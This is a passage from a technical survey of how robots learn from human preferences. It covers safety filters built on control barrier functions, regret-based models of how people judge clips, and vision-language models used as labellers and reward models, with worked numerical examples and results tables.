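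The program tries a gait only if

predicted score + λ × uncertainty > threshold for "very bad"

Suppose the threshold is 0, and a gait has a predicted score of −0.2 with an uncertainty of 1. If λ is 0.45, the gait's value is −0.2 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.25, which is above the threshold, so the program may try it. If λ is −0.45, the value is −0.65 and the program avoids the gait. A positive λ lets the program try unfamiliar gaits even when their predicted scores are somewhat below the threshold, so the user has to experience some bad ones before the program learns to avoid them.

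Li and colleagues set λ to 0.45 on the exoskeleton, arguing that an occasional bad gait is tolerable and that stricter methods can be too cautious to learn much. However, in their simulations, a λ of −0.45 led to fewer very bad choices and predicted preferences among the remaining gaits about as well as no restriction. The more cautious value, −0.45, therefore looks like the better default.

Three able-bodied people tried 40 gaits each, out of 1,750 combinations of step length, step duration and the two pelvis angles. The program learned from the first 30 walks and predicted the labels for the last ten. Most predictions were within one category of the user's answer. This is a lenient test, because a prediction of "neutral" passes unless the user answers "very bad". The maps still showed that all three people strongly disliked the smallest pelvis angles, so a team could leave those out for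 the next user, preferably after checking with more than three people.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes how engineers use similar methods to tune the controllers of other robots. However, some settings make the robot crash, and an ordinary comparison records only that the crashed attempt was judged worse than one other attempt.

*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) introduces CrashPBO, a program that lets the user report a crash directly. It then adds artificial answers in which the crashed setting loses to every setting that didn't crash. After eight successful attempts and two crashes, this gives 16 comparisons without another attempt. On artificial test functions, CrashPBO reduced crashes by 63%.

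Menn and colleagues also applied the method to quadcopter backflips, a swinging pendulum and a balancing one-wheeled robot, where each crash can require a manual reset and add wear. The 63% figure doesn't measure how much reset time the method saves on these machines. The method also can't prevent the first crash, and the researchers assume that the robot can recover from any crash. That assumption is reasonable for a small quadcopter in a padded room, but not for an exoskeleton with a person inside.

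### A filter between the policy and the motors

A safety filter checks each command just before the robot carries it out and changes any command that would lead to danger. It works the same way whether the command comes from random exploration, a query or the final policy, so it can protect the robot in all three cases.

One common design uses a control barrier function, h, which gives each state a number. States with h above zero are safe, and h = 0 marks the limit. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

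rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that determines how quickly the robot may approach the limit. The closer the robot is, the more slowly it has to move towards it.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall and must stay at least 50 centimetres away. Then h is its distance from the wall minus 50 centimetres. If it approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, so the condition becomes

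v ≤ α × h

With an α of 1 per second, the robot may approach the limit at up to 30 cm per second when it is 30 cm away, up to 10 cm per second when it is 10 cm away, and no further once it reaches the limit. If the policy outputs 30 cm per second when only 10 is allowed, the filter sends 10, the closest permitted command.

Real robots don't follow commands exactly, and cameras misjudge distances. Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, therefore added three safety margins. In the wall example, their condition becomes

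v ≤ (α × h − φ − a) / (1 + b)

where φ allows for errors in following commands, and a and b allow for errors in locating the obstacle. The robot now stops when h is (φ + a) / α, some way short of the limit. If the margins are too large, it can't pass between two obstacles even when there is plenty of room.

Cosner and colleagues let a user choose this trade-off. Their program proposed three settings of α, φ, a and b at a time, and the user compared the resulting runs and labelled each as safe or unsafe. The program searched along random lines, as LineCoSpar does, and used ROIAL's rule with a cautious λ of −0.5 to avoid settings likely to be unsafe.

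They tested it on a Unitree A1, a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles using its cameras. The user judged 90 runs in simulation, then 21 in a laboratory and nine on grass outdoors. With margins calculated for the worst case, the simulated robot stayed safe but made no progress towards its goal. With the user's preferred settings, the real robot got through the obstacles both indoors and outdoors. In the one-dimensional example, the user's preferred indoor settings would stop the robot 25 cm short of the limit, and the preferred outdoor settings would stop it 10 cm short.

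The search therefore changed the safety margins themselves, with minor safety violations in simulation. The proof requires a and b to be large enough for the worst error in locating obstacles. The researchers estimated b at 0.485, but the search only covered values up to 0.05, so the guarantee as stated doesn't cover the user's settings, though a larger a makes up for some of the difference. To keep the guarantee, a team would have to fix the margins that the proof requires and let people tune only behaviour within them, such as the route or the speed in open space.

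Even then, the guarantee holds only if the team knows several things in advance:

- a formula for h that covers the danger in question
- how the robot's commands change h
- the largest possible errors in following commands and in locating obstacles
- that the robot starts in a safe state and always has a permitted command available.

When there were several obstacles, sometimes no command satisfied every condition. Cosner and colleagues counted these cases as unsafe and kept the robot's speed within fixed limits.

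For the toast robot, an engineer could write h as the distance between the gripper and the nearest hand. Tearing a slice has no equally simple h, because writing one would require a model of how bread responds to force, which the team lacks. Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2022), in *Learning a Better Control Barrier Function*, note that a valid function is hard to construct for complicated constraints, but that it is usually possible to find a cautious one that also rules out some safe states. Starting with the cautious function and using data to allow more of those states seems sensible, but they tested this only on two simple systems, one of them a ball on a beam. A filter is therefore best at preventing collisions, and people still have to judge whether the robot handles the bread gently.

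### Asking before acting

The robot could also ask about its next action before taking it. In the method of Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, the robot first learns how valuable each action would be under many possible rewards. During the task, it asks a person to choose between two actions if the answer is likely to improve what it does next:

value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

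Suppose a car is stuck behind a slow lorry. For an impatient passenger, overtaking is worth 10 and slowing down is worth 4. For a nervous passenger, overtaking is worth 0 and slowing down is worth 8. If both types are equally likely, overtaking is worth 5 on average and slowing down 6, so the car would slow down. If it asks first and gets a reliable answer, the expected value rises to (10 + 8) / 2 = 9, so the question is worth 9 - 6 = 3. If both types preferred slowing down, the question would be worth nothing, even if their other preferences were uncertain. The program asks only if the question's value exceeds a threshold set by the researchers.

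In a driving simulation, 22 people tried this method and two others, one that asked questions whenever it was uncertain and one that asked at random. Among those who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from the one they wanted by 8% with this method, 15% with the uncertainty-based method and 11% with the random one. This method asked slightly fewer questions than either alternative and never asked the same one twice in a row. The uncertainty-based method asked about ten questions, most of them repeats.

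However, the person has to answer at once, which a driver in traffic may be unable to do. A robot arm can often stop and wait, but the two sets of joint movements the person must choose between are hard to picture. Myers and colleagues suggest showing both actions in a simulator, which doesn't help a team without one. They tested the method on a physical Fetch arm, but used policies trained in simulation, a scripted labeller, and only starting positions from which the simulated robot had succeeded. The test showed that the method can run on a real arm, but not that people can answer such questions well or that asking prevents accidents.

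### Correcting the robot by hand

A person standing next to a robot arm can push it away from a mistake. The push stops the movement and also provides a comparison, because it shows that the person prefers the new path to the old one.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) uses this idea to train one reward model on three kinds of human feedback. If a person guides the arm through a whole task, the program makes slightly distorted copies of the trajectory and assumes the person's version is better than each copy. If they correct part of a movement, the program assumes their segment is better than both the robot's original and distorted copies of the correction. If they rank two of the robot's attempts, it assumes only that the higher-ranked one is better. The Bradley-Terry model then applies to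 all these comparisons.

The program uses the geometry of the arm's joints to calculate the path with the highest learned reward. It doesn't learn a policy by trial and error, which Mehta and Losey consider slow and possibly unsafe when a person is within reach. The arm yields when the person pushes it.

Fifteen people taught a physical Franka arm one of three tasks: carrying a cup close to the table, keeping its distance from the user, or scooping and pouring. Each person gave two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, and teaching took about ten minutes in total. Two other methods, which had to train a policy, took more than 15 minutes on average and did worse on all three tasks. Participants rated the new method better at learning than the alternatives, but not significantly easier to teach.

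Calculating a path from geometry works when the task depends mainly on where the arm goes. It wouldn't predict whether a slice of toast will slide off the spatula, so the robot still has to try that movement physically.

In *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Franka arm learned by trial and error while a person watched and took over with a hand-held controller when necessary. Each time the person took over, the program recorded their action as better than the one the policy had just proposed. The robot carried out only the person's action, so it did not have to try the worse one. Training then moved the policy towards the person's action and away from the rejected one, but less strongly where the robot's estimates suggested that it could now do as well as the person.

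The person doesn't have to be a skilled operator. In the hardest task, moving a bag of sand, people normally steered the arm back towards a good path, and the policy succeeded 68% of the time. When they only moved the arm away from danger, without helping it towards the goal, the policy still succeeded 52% of the time. The same change reduced success from 66% to 30% for a method that imitates people's corrections more directly.

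Somebody still has to watch the robot throughout training, although they needed to take over less often as it improved. They also have to react in time. A person can redirect an arm that is drifting towards the side of a bell, as in one of the tasks, but probably can't catch a slice of toast that the robot has already flung. For fast movements, the team would also need a speed limit or an automatic safety filter.

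## What should people be asked, and what do their answers mean?

A reward model learned from comparisons depends on an assumption about how people choose between clips, usually that they tend to prefer the one with the higher total reward. This assumption can be wrong when the clips are short.

Suppose a person compares two clips of a robot arm carrying toast on a spatula. In the first, the slice is slipping off, and the robot saves it with a sharp tilt that knocks the tray. In the second, the slice is secure, but the robot gently tips the spatula until nothing can stop the slice from falling, and the clip ends before it lands. Most people would probably prefer the first clip, even though the knock is the only event in either clip that lowers the reward.

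### Total reward or regret?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the robot's decisions were. They measure this by regret, meaning how far the choices in a segment fell short of the best available. If nothing depends on chance,

regret = best total from the start − (reward during the segment + best total from the end)

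where the best total is the most reward the robot could still earn from that point. In the toast example, let putting the slice on the plate earn 10 and knocking the tray cost 1.

| Clip | Reward during the clip | Best total from the start | Best total from the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the slipping slice | −1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Tipping the secure slice | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

From that starting position, even a perfect policy would have had to knock the tray, so the save has no regret. The Bradley-Terry model gives a 27% chance that people prefer the save if they choose by total reward, and a chance of over 99.9% if they choose by regret. Knox and colleagues use a similar example, in which one car escapes a crash with a scrape while another speeds towards a brick wall.

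The two readings agree when people compare complete attempts that begin in the same state and chance doesn't affect what happens. Both attempts then have the same best possible total at the start and nothing left to earn at the end. A team can therefore avoid much of the problem by showing people complete attempts, though these take longer to watch.

Chance makes people's answers harder to interpret, because a bad decision can turn out well. If a robot flings a slice across the kitchen and it lands on the plate, the total reward is high. The general form of regret uses the expected result of each action, so it counts the throw as a bad decision wherever the slice lands. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how researchers train and ask them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training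 procedures and screens for collecting answers that steer people towards a chosen way of judging. At a minimum, a team should tell people whether a lucky success counts.

Knox and colleagues tested which reading fits real answers, using a simple game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. They taught people the rewards as sums of money and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people. Regret predicted answers not used for fitting better than total reward did, but neither predicted individual answers well. The cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for a coin toss, 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%.

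The choice of reading mattered most when there were few answers. With about 180 or more, both readings always led to nearly optimal policies. With 18 to 90, the regret reading did so more often than the total-reward reading. The researchers had also collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model. Without them, that model did worse than a random policy.

Comparisons based on regret can also reveal the level of the reward, which comparisons of total reward don't. Adding 10 to the reward at every step can change which actions are best, and therefore the regret. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited answers based on regret always reveal which policies are best, even if the person never makes a mistake, whereas answers based on total reward may not. Suppose a robot can play safe and earn 0, or take a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. A person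 who judges only outcomes will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10.

These advantages depend on people recognising a good decision. Someone who has never worked with a robot arm, for example, may not know whether it could have gripped the spatula faster. *SP3O* (2026) warns that people may not recognise good decisions in complicated environments, and proposes a model between the two readings.

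### Learning a policy without a reward model

Calculating regret requires knowing how well the best policy would do, which changes whenever the learned reward changes. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the calculation by learning the policy directly.

Their method, CPL, uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its choices. The best policy then takes good actions often and poor actions rarely, instead of always taking the single best one. If π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s, then

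regret of one action = −α × log π(a | s)

where α sets how much randomness is worth. An action that the best policy would almost certainly take has almost no regret. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives

P(person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (sum of log π over A − sum of log π over B)))

leaving out discounting. Suppose α is 1 and each segment has two actions. If the current policy gives the actions in A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.2. If it gives those in B 0.2 and 0.5, their product is 0.1. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 67%. If the person does choose A, training makes its actions more likely relative to those in B.

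The program trains without learning a reward model or value estimates, and without new rollouts. It can't add a constant to every action's score, because the probabilities in each state have to sum to one. But when there are few answers, many policies fit them equally well, including some that favour unrecorded actions. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected segment's sum less weight, which makes recorded actions more likely overall.

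The tests of CPL used six simulated Meta-World tasks and a scripted labeller that chose by regret, as CPL assumes people do. With 10,000 comparisons, CPL beat learning a reward and then running offline reinforcement learning on five of the six tasks. When both methods learned from camera images instead of exact positions, they did about equally well, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours and the other method took 16.5. CPL did even better when the labeller compared every possible pair of 2,500 segments, but that takes about 3.1 million comparisons, more than any person could make.

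With 100 or 500 human answers, the results were mixed. On one set of recordings of a simulated hopper, CPL scored 109 and ordinary reward learning scored 89. On one set from a simulated walker, CPL scored 48 and ordinary reward learning scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who judged the walker followed fixed rules that didn't match regret. For these tests, they also had to train a separate model to predict people's choices between whole segments, then used it to label many more pairs. They didn't try CPL on a physical robot.

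According to *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), a method based on regret can mistake differences in skill for chance in the environment if recordings from several policies are mixed and it doesn't know which policy produced each trajectory. A team that has saved months of recordings should therefore note which policy made each one.

### Mistakes, ties and changes of mind

Researchers often add errors to a scripted labeller to make it more like a person. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts five standard kinds: random variation, short-sightedness, plain mistakes, skipped questions and ties. In the noisier of its two settings, 20% of labels are wrong, and each step counts 0.85 times as much as the next one. A step ten steps before the end therefore counts about 20% as much as the last, much as a person might remember the end of a task better than the beginning.

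How often people choose wrongly depends on which pair of trajectories they are comparing. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models people who make more errors when two trajectories are similar. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this only if similar trajectories also have similar rewards. Two toast clips may look almost identical except for a small tear at the edge of one slice. If tearing greatly lowers the reward, the Bradley-Terry model predicts few errors, but a person may not notice the tear.

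People also disagree with themselves. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes annotators who judge the same pair differently at different times, as well as conflicts between annotators. In two datasets of people's ratings of chatbot answers, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical annotator routinely gave similar answers scores at least 15 points apart, so removing a few unreliable people would not have solved the problem. Judging robots may be easier or harder than judging text, but a team can measure how consistent its annotators are by repeating some queries. If people change their answer on 20% of repeated pairs, and the errors are independent, each answer is wrong about 11% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would then correctly predict only about 89% of new answers.

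A tie is useful because it teaches the reward model that two trajectories are about equally good. If the model gives one trajectory a total reward 2 higher than the other, it predicts an 88% chance that the person prefers it. When the person calls them a tie, training counts half a vote for each and narrows the gap in proportion to the error, 0.88 − 0.5 = 0.38. "I can't tell" means something different, because the person may not have seen enough to judge. Knox and colleagues offered both options, kept the ties and discarded the "I can't tell" answers.

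Replacing a scripted labeller with people sometimes makes little difference. In the studies described earlier, a handful of people taught robots to orbit a room or open a drawer about as well as a script did. Crowdsourced answers from people with varied tastes were much harder to predict, possibly because people agree less about taste than about whether a drawer is open.

Adding random errors to a scripted labeller's answers may be an easier test than using real people. Random errors partly cancel out over many answers, but a person who never notices small tears makes the same mistake every time. Yang and colleagues, who learned features from recordings before using any comparisons, reversed up to 20% of their script's answers about a simulated four-legged robot. Their method's scores fell only gradually and stayed above those of the alternatives.

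### Better at what?

Some apparent mistakes come from the question. If one robot puts the toast on the plate with its bare gripper and another uses the spatula but drops the slice, a person may prefer either, depending on whether they are thinking about hygiene or plating. Torne and colleagues therefore ask which trajectory is better on each of several axes, such as speed, hygiene or smoothness. Their method, Freeform Preference Learning or FPL, repeats five steps:

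1. Show a person two complete trajectories side by side, and ask which is better on each axis or whether they are equal.
2. Train a reward model that takes the name of an axis along with the camera images.
3. Score every trajectory on every axis.
4. Train a policy to copy the recorded actions, telling it the scores of the trajectory it is copying.
5. Run the policy while asking for high scores, and add the new rollouts to the pool.

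For the toast task, people named the axes themselves. They used 41 different labels, which fell into six groups, and answered about five questions per pair. For the other three tasks on the physical robot, the axes were set in advance, according to the researchers' description of the answer screen, so the toast task is the main test of letting people choose their own axes.

The reward model applies the Bradley-Terry model to each axis separately. A trajectory's total on an axis is the sum of its scores at each moment, and each score can depend on everything the cameras have recorded up to then. People make all the comparisons, but the network that learns from them starts out as a vision-language model, one already trained on images or video together with text. Answers about "speed" can therefore also help it score "fast" or "efficient".

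The policy is reward-conditioned, which means that its instructions include the scores it should aim for. Torne and colleagues first convert each score to a common scale:

(score − average score on that axis) / standard deviation on that axis

If hygiene scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, a trajectory that scores 8 gets a standardized score of 2. During training, a trajectory in which the robot grips the toast directly might have a low standardized score for hygiene and a high one for speed. When the policy runs, the team can set both scores high. Poor attempts are useful because the policy learns from them what low-scoring behavior looks like, and this training needs no trial and error between rounds of rollouts.

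The researchers tested FPL on a physical Franka arm, with 20 rollouts per method on each task. Filtered behaviour cloning copies the demonstrations and any successful rollouts. The last two columns show policies trained the same way as FPL's, but on a single question about overall quality. One used as many pairs as FPL, and the other used more so that it had about as many labels as FPL.

| Task | Pairs | Rollouts collected | FPL | Filtered cloning | Overall preference, same pairs | Overall preference, more labels |
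|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the table | 325 | 270 | 94% | 65% | 64% | 77% |
| Plate the toast | 295 | 128 | 70% | 30% | 0% | 10% |
| Fold shorts | 239 | 130 | 55% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Put a cube in a chosen bowl | 250 | 400 | 81% | 29% | 43% | 19% |
| Average | | | 75% | 37% | 33% | 34% |

The bowl task favours FPL because FPL's axes included the three target bowls, and a policy can't learn which bowl someone will want next from a question about overall quality. Without this task, FPL keeps most of its advantage, averaging 73% against 40% for filtered cloning and 39% for the overall preference with more labels. The result for shorts is less certain because the difference between 55% and 30% is only five attempts out of 20, and the overall-preference method received 1,336 labels there, although ten axes for 239 pairs would allow up to 2,390.

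FPL's advantage is larger when measured by labeling time than by number of labels. Torne and colleagues report that people gave FPL's labels about 1.85 times as fast as overall preferences, because they could answer several questions after watching one pair. A pair with five questions would take about 5 / 1.85 = 2.7 times as long as a pair with one. For the toast, FPL's 1,477 labels would have taken about as long as 800 overall preferences. The alternative used 1,492 overall preferences, nearly twice as much human time, and succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 70% for FPL.

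More informative questions may explain only part of FPL's success. In a simulated task of sorting two objects, the researchers averaged FPL's scores across the axes and used them to train a policy with a version of advantage-weighted regression. This policy succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 84% for FPL, although both used the same kind of reward model. A reward-conditioned policy trained on overall preferences reached 79%. In this task, how the policy used the reward mattered far more than the number of axes.

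Separate axes did help the robot combine good qualities from different trajectories. In another simulation's recordings, an arm put a nut on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. FPL learned to reach the right peg in 253 steps, while policies trained on overall preferences took more than 390. The researchers could also send FPL's policy to the left peg by changing the requested scores, without retraining it. The overall-preference policies reached that peg at least 96% of the time too, but took over 50% longer.

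Torne and colleagues list three limits: people still have to provide comparisons, somebody has to choose which scores to request, and each policy works with a fixed set of axes. The choice of scores affects safety as well as success, because requesting more speed than any recording shows could make the robot behave unpredictably. If nobody names tearing as an axis, the reward model may never learn about it.

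### Telling the robot what to change

A person could also watch one trajectory and say how to improve it. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) turn comments such as "move faster" into preferences. They first train a network on pairs of trajectories and sentences that describe how the two trajectories in each pair differ. The network turns each trajectory and each sentence into a list of numbers, so that adding a sentence's numbers to a trajectory's gives roughly the numbers for a trajectory with the change the sentence describes.

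In a simplified example, a trajectory has two features, speed and distance from a hot pan. If the robot's trajectory is (0.2, 0.1) and the comment "move farther from the pan" adds (0, 0.5), the improved trajectory is (0.2, 0.6), which no robot has to perform. Using the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model learns to score the improved trajectory above the original. The person could have said "move faster" instead, which would have given (0.7, 0.1). Since they mentioned the pan, the reward model also learns to score (0.2, 0.6) above (0.7, 0.1). One comment therefore shows both what the person wants to change and what matters most to them.

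Ten people tried both comments and ordinary comparisons with a physical WidowX arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 queries of each type, and half started with comments. Comments led to survey scores 23.9% higher on average, and people rated the trajectory with the highest learned reward significantly better over the course of the test. Each comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison, including typing. Nine people found comments time-efficient, while only one said the same of comparisons. But eight found comparisons convenient, compared with six for comments, perhaps because clicking is easier than thinking of something to say.

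*Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used information gain to choose which trajectory to show next. Ten people gave this method survey scores 8.31% higher than random selection, but the improvement in their ratings of the robot's behaviour was not statistically significant. The program had only 32 trajectories to choose from and showed 20 of them, so the two methods must often have picked the same ones.

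These studies tested whether the reward could be used to pick a good trajectory from the 32 recordings, and didn't train a policy to produce a new one. The network that interpreted the comments also had to be trained on 321 other trajectories and 496 sentences about speed, the pan and the spoon. It couldn't interpret "don't tear the toast" unless its training data included tearing. Hirota and colleagues also say that each comment had to concern a single feature, and that vague comments such as "Be careful around that stove" remain a problem for future work.

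### What does an hour of answers buy?

We can use the reported speeds to compare the three kinds of question. Suppose an overall comparison takes a minute, people compare trajectories on five axes, and the robot needs 90 seconds per trajectory, including the reset. If the team shows each trajectory only once, an hour of a person's time gives the following.

| Question | Answers | Trajectories needed | Robot time |
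|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better overall? | 60 | 120 | 3.0 hours |
| Which is better on each axis? | 111 | 44 | 1.1 hours |
| What should the robot change? | 68 | 68 | 1.7 hours |

Comparisons on separate axes give the most answers per minute and per rollout. The five answers about a pair usually contain less information than five answers about different pairs, since a smooth rollout is often also a tidy one. A comment may contain more information than a single answer because the person chooses what to mention. The answers-per-minute figures come from different tasks and people, and neither study compared axes with comments directly.

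Even so, a team that has to train a policy on a physical robot should start by asking people to judge whole rollouts on separate axes. Of the three approaches, only this one has clearly beaten filtered cloning on a real arm, and it took less human time than asking for the same number of overall preferences. Comments are a good choice when a robot already has many recorded ways of doing a task and a new user wants to find the one they like. If a team can ask only one question, it should at least tell people how to weigh the criteria against each other, such as a clean spatula against a dropped slice.

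## Can a pretrained vision-language model stand in for the person?

Researchers use vision-language models to replace people in two ways. They can show a model two stretches of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward to its answers as if a person had given them. They can also train a general reward model once, on recordings of many robots, and use it to score behaviour on new tasks from a written instruction, without any comparisons. In both cases, the person only has to describe the task.

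### Asking a model which is better

*RL-VLM-F* (2024) describes a procedure that several later methods build on. A robot practises in simulation while a program saves camera images. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick two images at random and give them to the model, along with a goal such as opening the drawer.
2. Ask the model to describe both images and compare how well each achieves the goal.
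3. Give the model its own analysis and ask for a verdict: first, second or no difference.
4. Discard the ties, and fit a reward model to the other verdicts using the Bradley-Terry model.

On six of seven simulated tasks, policies trained on a vision-language model's answers did at least as well as policies trained on a scripted labeller's. Asking the model to compare images also worked better than asking it to score them between 0 and 1. In the drawer task, the learned score stayed at zero throughout a successful attempt, probably because the model had scored nearly every image zero.

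The verdicts were less accurate when the two images showed similar progress. Google's Gemini-Pro judged cloth folding so poorly that the researchers switched to GPT-4V for that task. In the robot-arm tasks, they made the arm transparent so that the model would base its verdicts on the object. That is easy in a simulator, but with a physical robot somebody would have to edit the images. A single image also can't show how the toast got to the plate.

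*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling to pairs of recorded images and then uses offline reinforcement learning. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents PLARE, which compares recorded segments instead. PLARE shows Gemini the first, middle and last frame of each segment, then trains a policy directly on the resulting preference labels using contrastive preference learning, without a reward model.

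The researchers collected 10,000 verdicts for each of four simulated tasks and checked them against the true reward. The last three columns give the policies' success rates.

| Task | Correct verdicts | Behaviour cloning | Gemini's verdicts | True verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 62% | 85% | 87% |
| Sweep into a hole | 69% | 49% | 66% | 84% |
| Slide a plate | 81% | 39% | 59% | 57% |
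| Open a door | 70% | 58% | 71% | 85% |

More than a quarter of Gemini's verdicts were wrong, but using them still achieved 69% of the average improvement over behaviour cloning that came from using correct ones. This result is slightly optimistic, because the researchers chose some training settings separately for each task based on the policies' success rates. Without a simulator, measuring those rates would require rollouts on a real robot.

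A large number of verdicts from the model can make up for their lower accuracy. By the formula for information gain, a verdict that is right 70% of the time provides at most 1 − H(0.7) = 0.12 bits. An answer that is right 89% of the time, as in the earlier example of a person who sometimes contradicts themselves, provides up to 0.5 bits. About four of the model's verdicts therefore provide as much information as one of that person's answers, but only if the model's mistakes are random.

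Gemini took about ten hours to give 10,000 verdicts, or 3.6 seconds each, which is no faster than the people in the 2017 experiments. But a program can collect the verdicts overnight, and few people would answer 10,000 queries.

Luu and colleagues also tested PLARE on a physical Sawyer arm that had to lift a banana and open a drawer. They recorded 100 keyboard-controlled attempts, about 60% of them successful, and had Gemini compare 1,000 pairs. PLARE succeeded more often than the other methods based on vision-language models, though each had only ten trials. In the later work on copying answers by optimal transport, a Sawyer arm learned the same two tasks from five and ten human comparisons. A person can compare ten pairs of short clips in about a minute, so a vision-language model would save little labelling time on a narrow task like this.

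Models do worse on unfamiliar recordings in which the difference between attempts is subtle. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini on real-robot trajectories, using the questions from RL-VLM-F. When both trajectories showed attempts at the same task, the model identified the better one only 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It saw only the last frame of each trajectory, so some of the robots' failures may not have been visible.

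Newer models agree with people more often, at least about text. In *R^3* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol matched the majority verdict of three people on 93 of 100 written responses to robot prompts, while each person matched it on 94.7 on average. But checking whether a response names the right object is easier than deciding which of two robots handled toast better.

### One reward model for many robots

A general reward model has to recognise failure, but most recordings of robots are successful demonstrations. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures by changing the instruction paired with a video or by cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They then trained two vision-language models on about 45,000 attempts, teaching them to score each one from 1 to 5. For the smaller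 model, the artificial failures reduced the average error from 1.45 points to 0.85.

On instructions that were not in its training data, the larger model's scores were off by an average of 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.81 for GPT-5. The larger model's error varied a lot between robots, averaging 1.39 points on recordings of one two-armed robot, so a team should check the model on its own robot before relying on it.

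Robometer also learns from comparisons. Liang and colleagues trained it on more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, including videos of people. It starts as a vision-language model and receives an instruction and two videos of eight frames each. Training minimises

loss = progress loss + preference loss + success loss

The progress loss applies mainly to expert demonstrations. If a demonstration has T frames, the target for frame t is t / T. In an eight-frame demonstration of a robot serving toast, the target is 0.25 for the second frame and 1 for the last. A failed attempt has no obvious target, because it's unclear how much progress a robot has made while pushing a slice around the tray. The preference loss is the usual cross-entropy loss and only requires knowing which video is better. The success loss trains the network to recognise when the task is finished.

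When a robot uses Robometer, its reward is the progress estimate for its own video, with no second video to compare. The comparisons still improve this estimate because all three losses train the same network. They come from three sources:

- **Different results:** A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task, and an attempt that people scored higher beats one they scored lower.
- **Mismatched tasks:** The program takes videos of two different tasks and shows the network one of the two instructions. The video that belongs to the instruction wins, and the target progress for the other is zero.
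- **Rewound videos:** The program plays part of a demonstration backwards, and the forward version wins.

Only the first source requires a person or another program to have judged the attempts. A rewound toast video shows the slice moving from the plate back to the tray, much as if the robot were undoing its work. Removing rewound videos reduced accuracy more than removing either of the other two sources. However, a successful attempt played backwards will never show a slice tearing.

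Liang and colleagues tested the reward models on new recordings from three universities. Three of the six embodiments, which included human hands, were not in Robometer's training data. The models ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The score below is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Reward model | Ranking score |
|---|---|
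| Robometer, without the preference loss | 0.31 |
| Robometer, without failed attempts | 0.54 |
| Robometer | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.55 |
| RoboReward, smaller model | 0.50 |
| RoboReward, larger model | 0.47 |

If there were no ties, a score of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoboReward because it has only five possible scores and so produces more ties, which add nothing under this metric. On RoboReward's own benchmark, its larger model had an average error of 0.67 points, compared with 0.75 for a smaller Robometer trained on the same data.

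The wording of the instruction can also change the score. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,390 real trajectories with several wordings each. One model gave opposite scores to the same video depending on whether the instruction was to pick up a radish and then put it in a pink bowl, or to put it in the bowl after picking it up. When the wording switched between describing an action and describing its result, GPT-5.1 judged 30% of trajectories a success under one wording and a failure under another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for 16%, and RoboReward's two models for 9% and 11%. RoboReward had an advantage because the videos came from its own benchmark, and newer general models may do better. A team can check for this without robot time by scoring a few recordings under several wordings.

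### Do the policies improve?

In both projects, the researchers improved a pretrained policy by reinforcement learning on a physical arm, using the general reward model without further training. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Before training | RoboReward | Robometer | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | not tested | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 80% | not tested | 90% |
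| Move a bowl from a rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% | not tested |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% | not tested |

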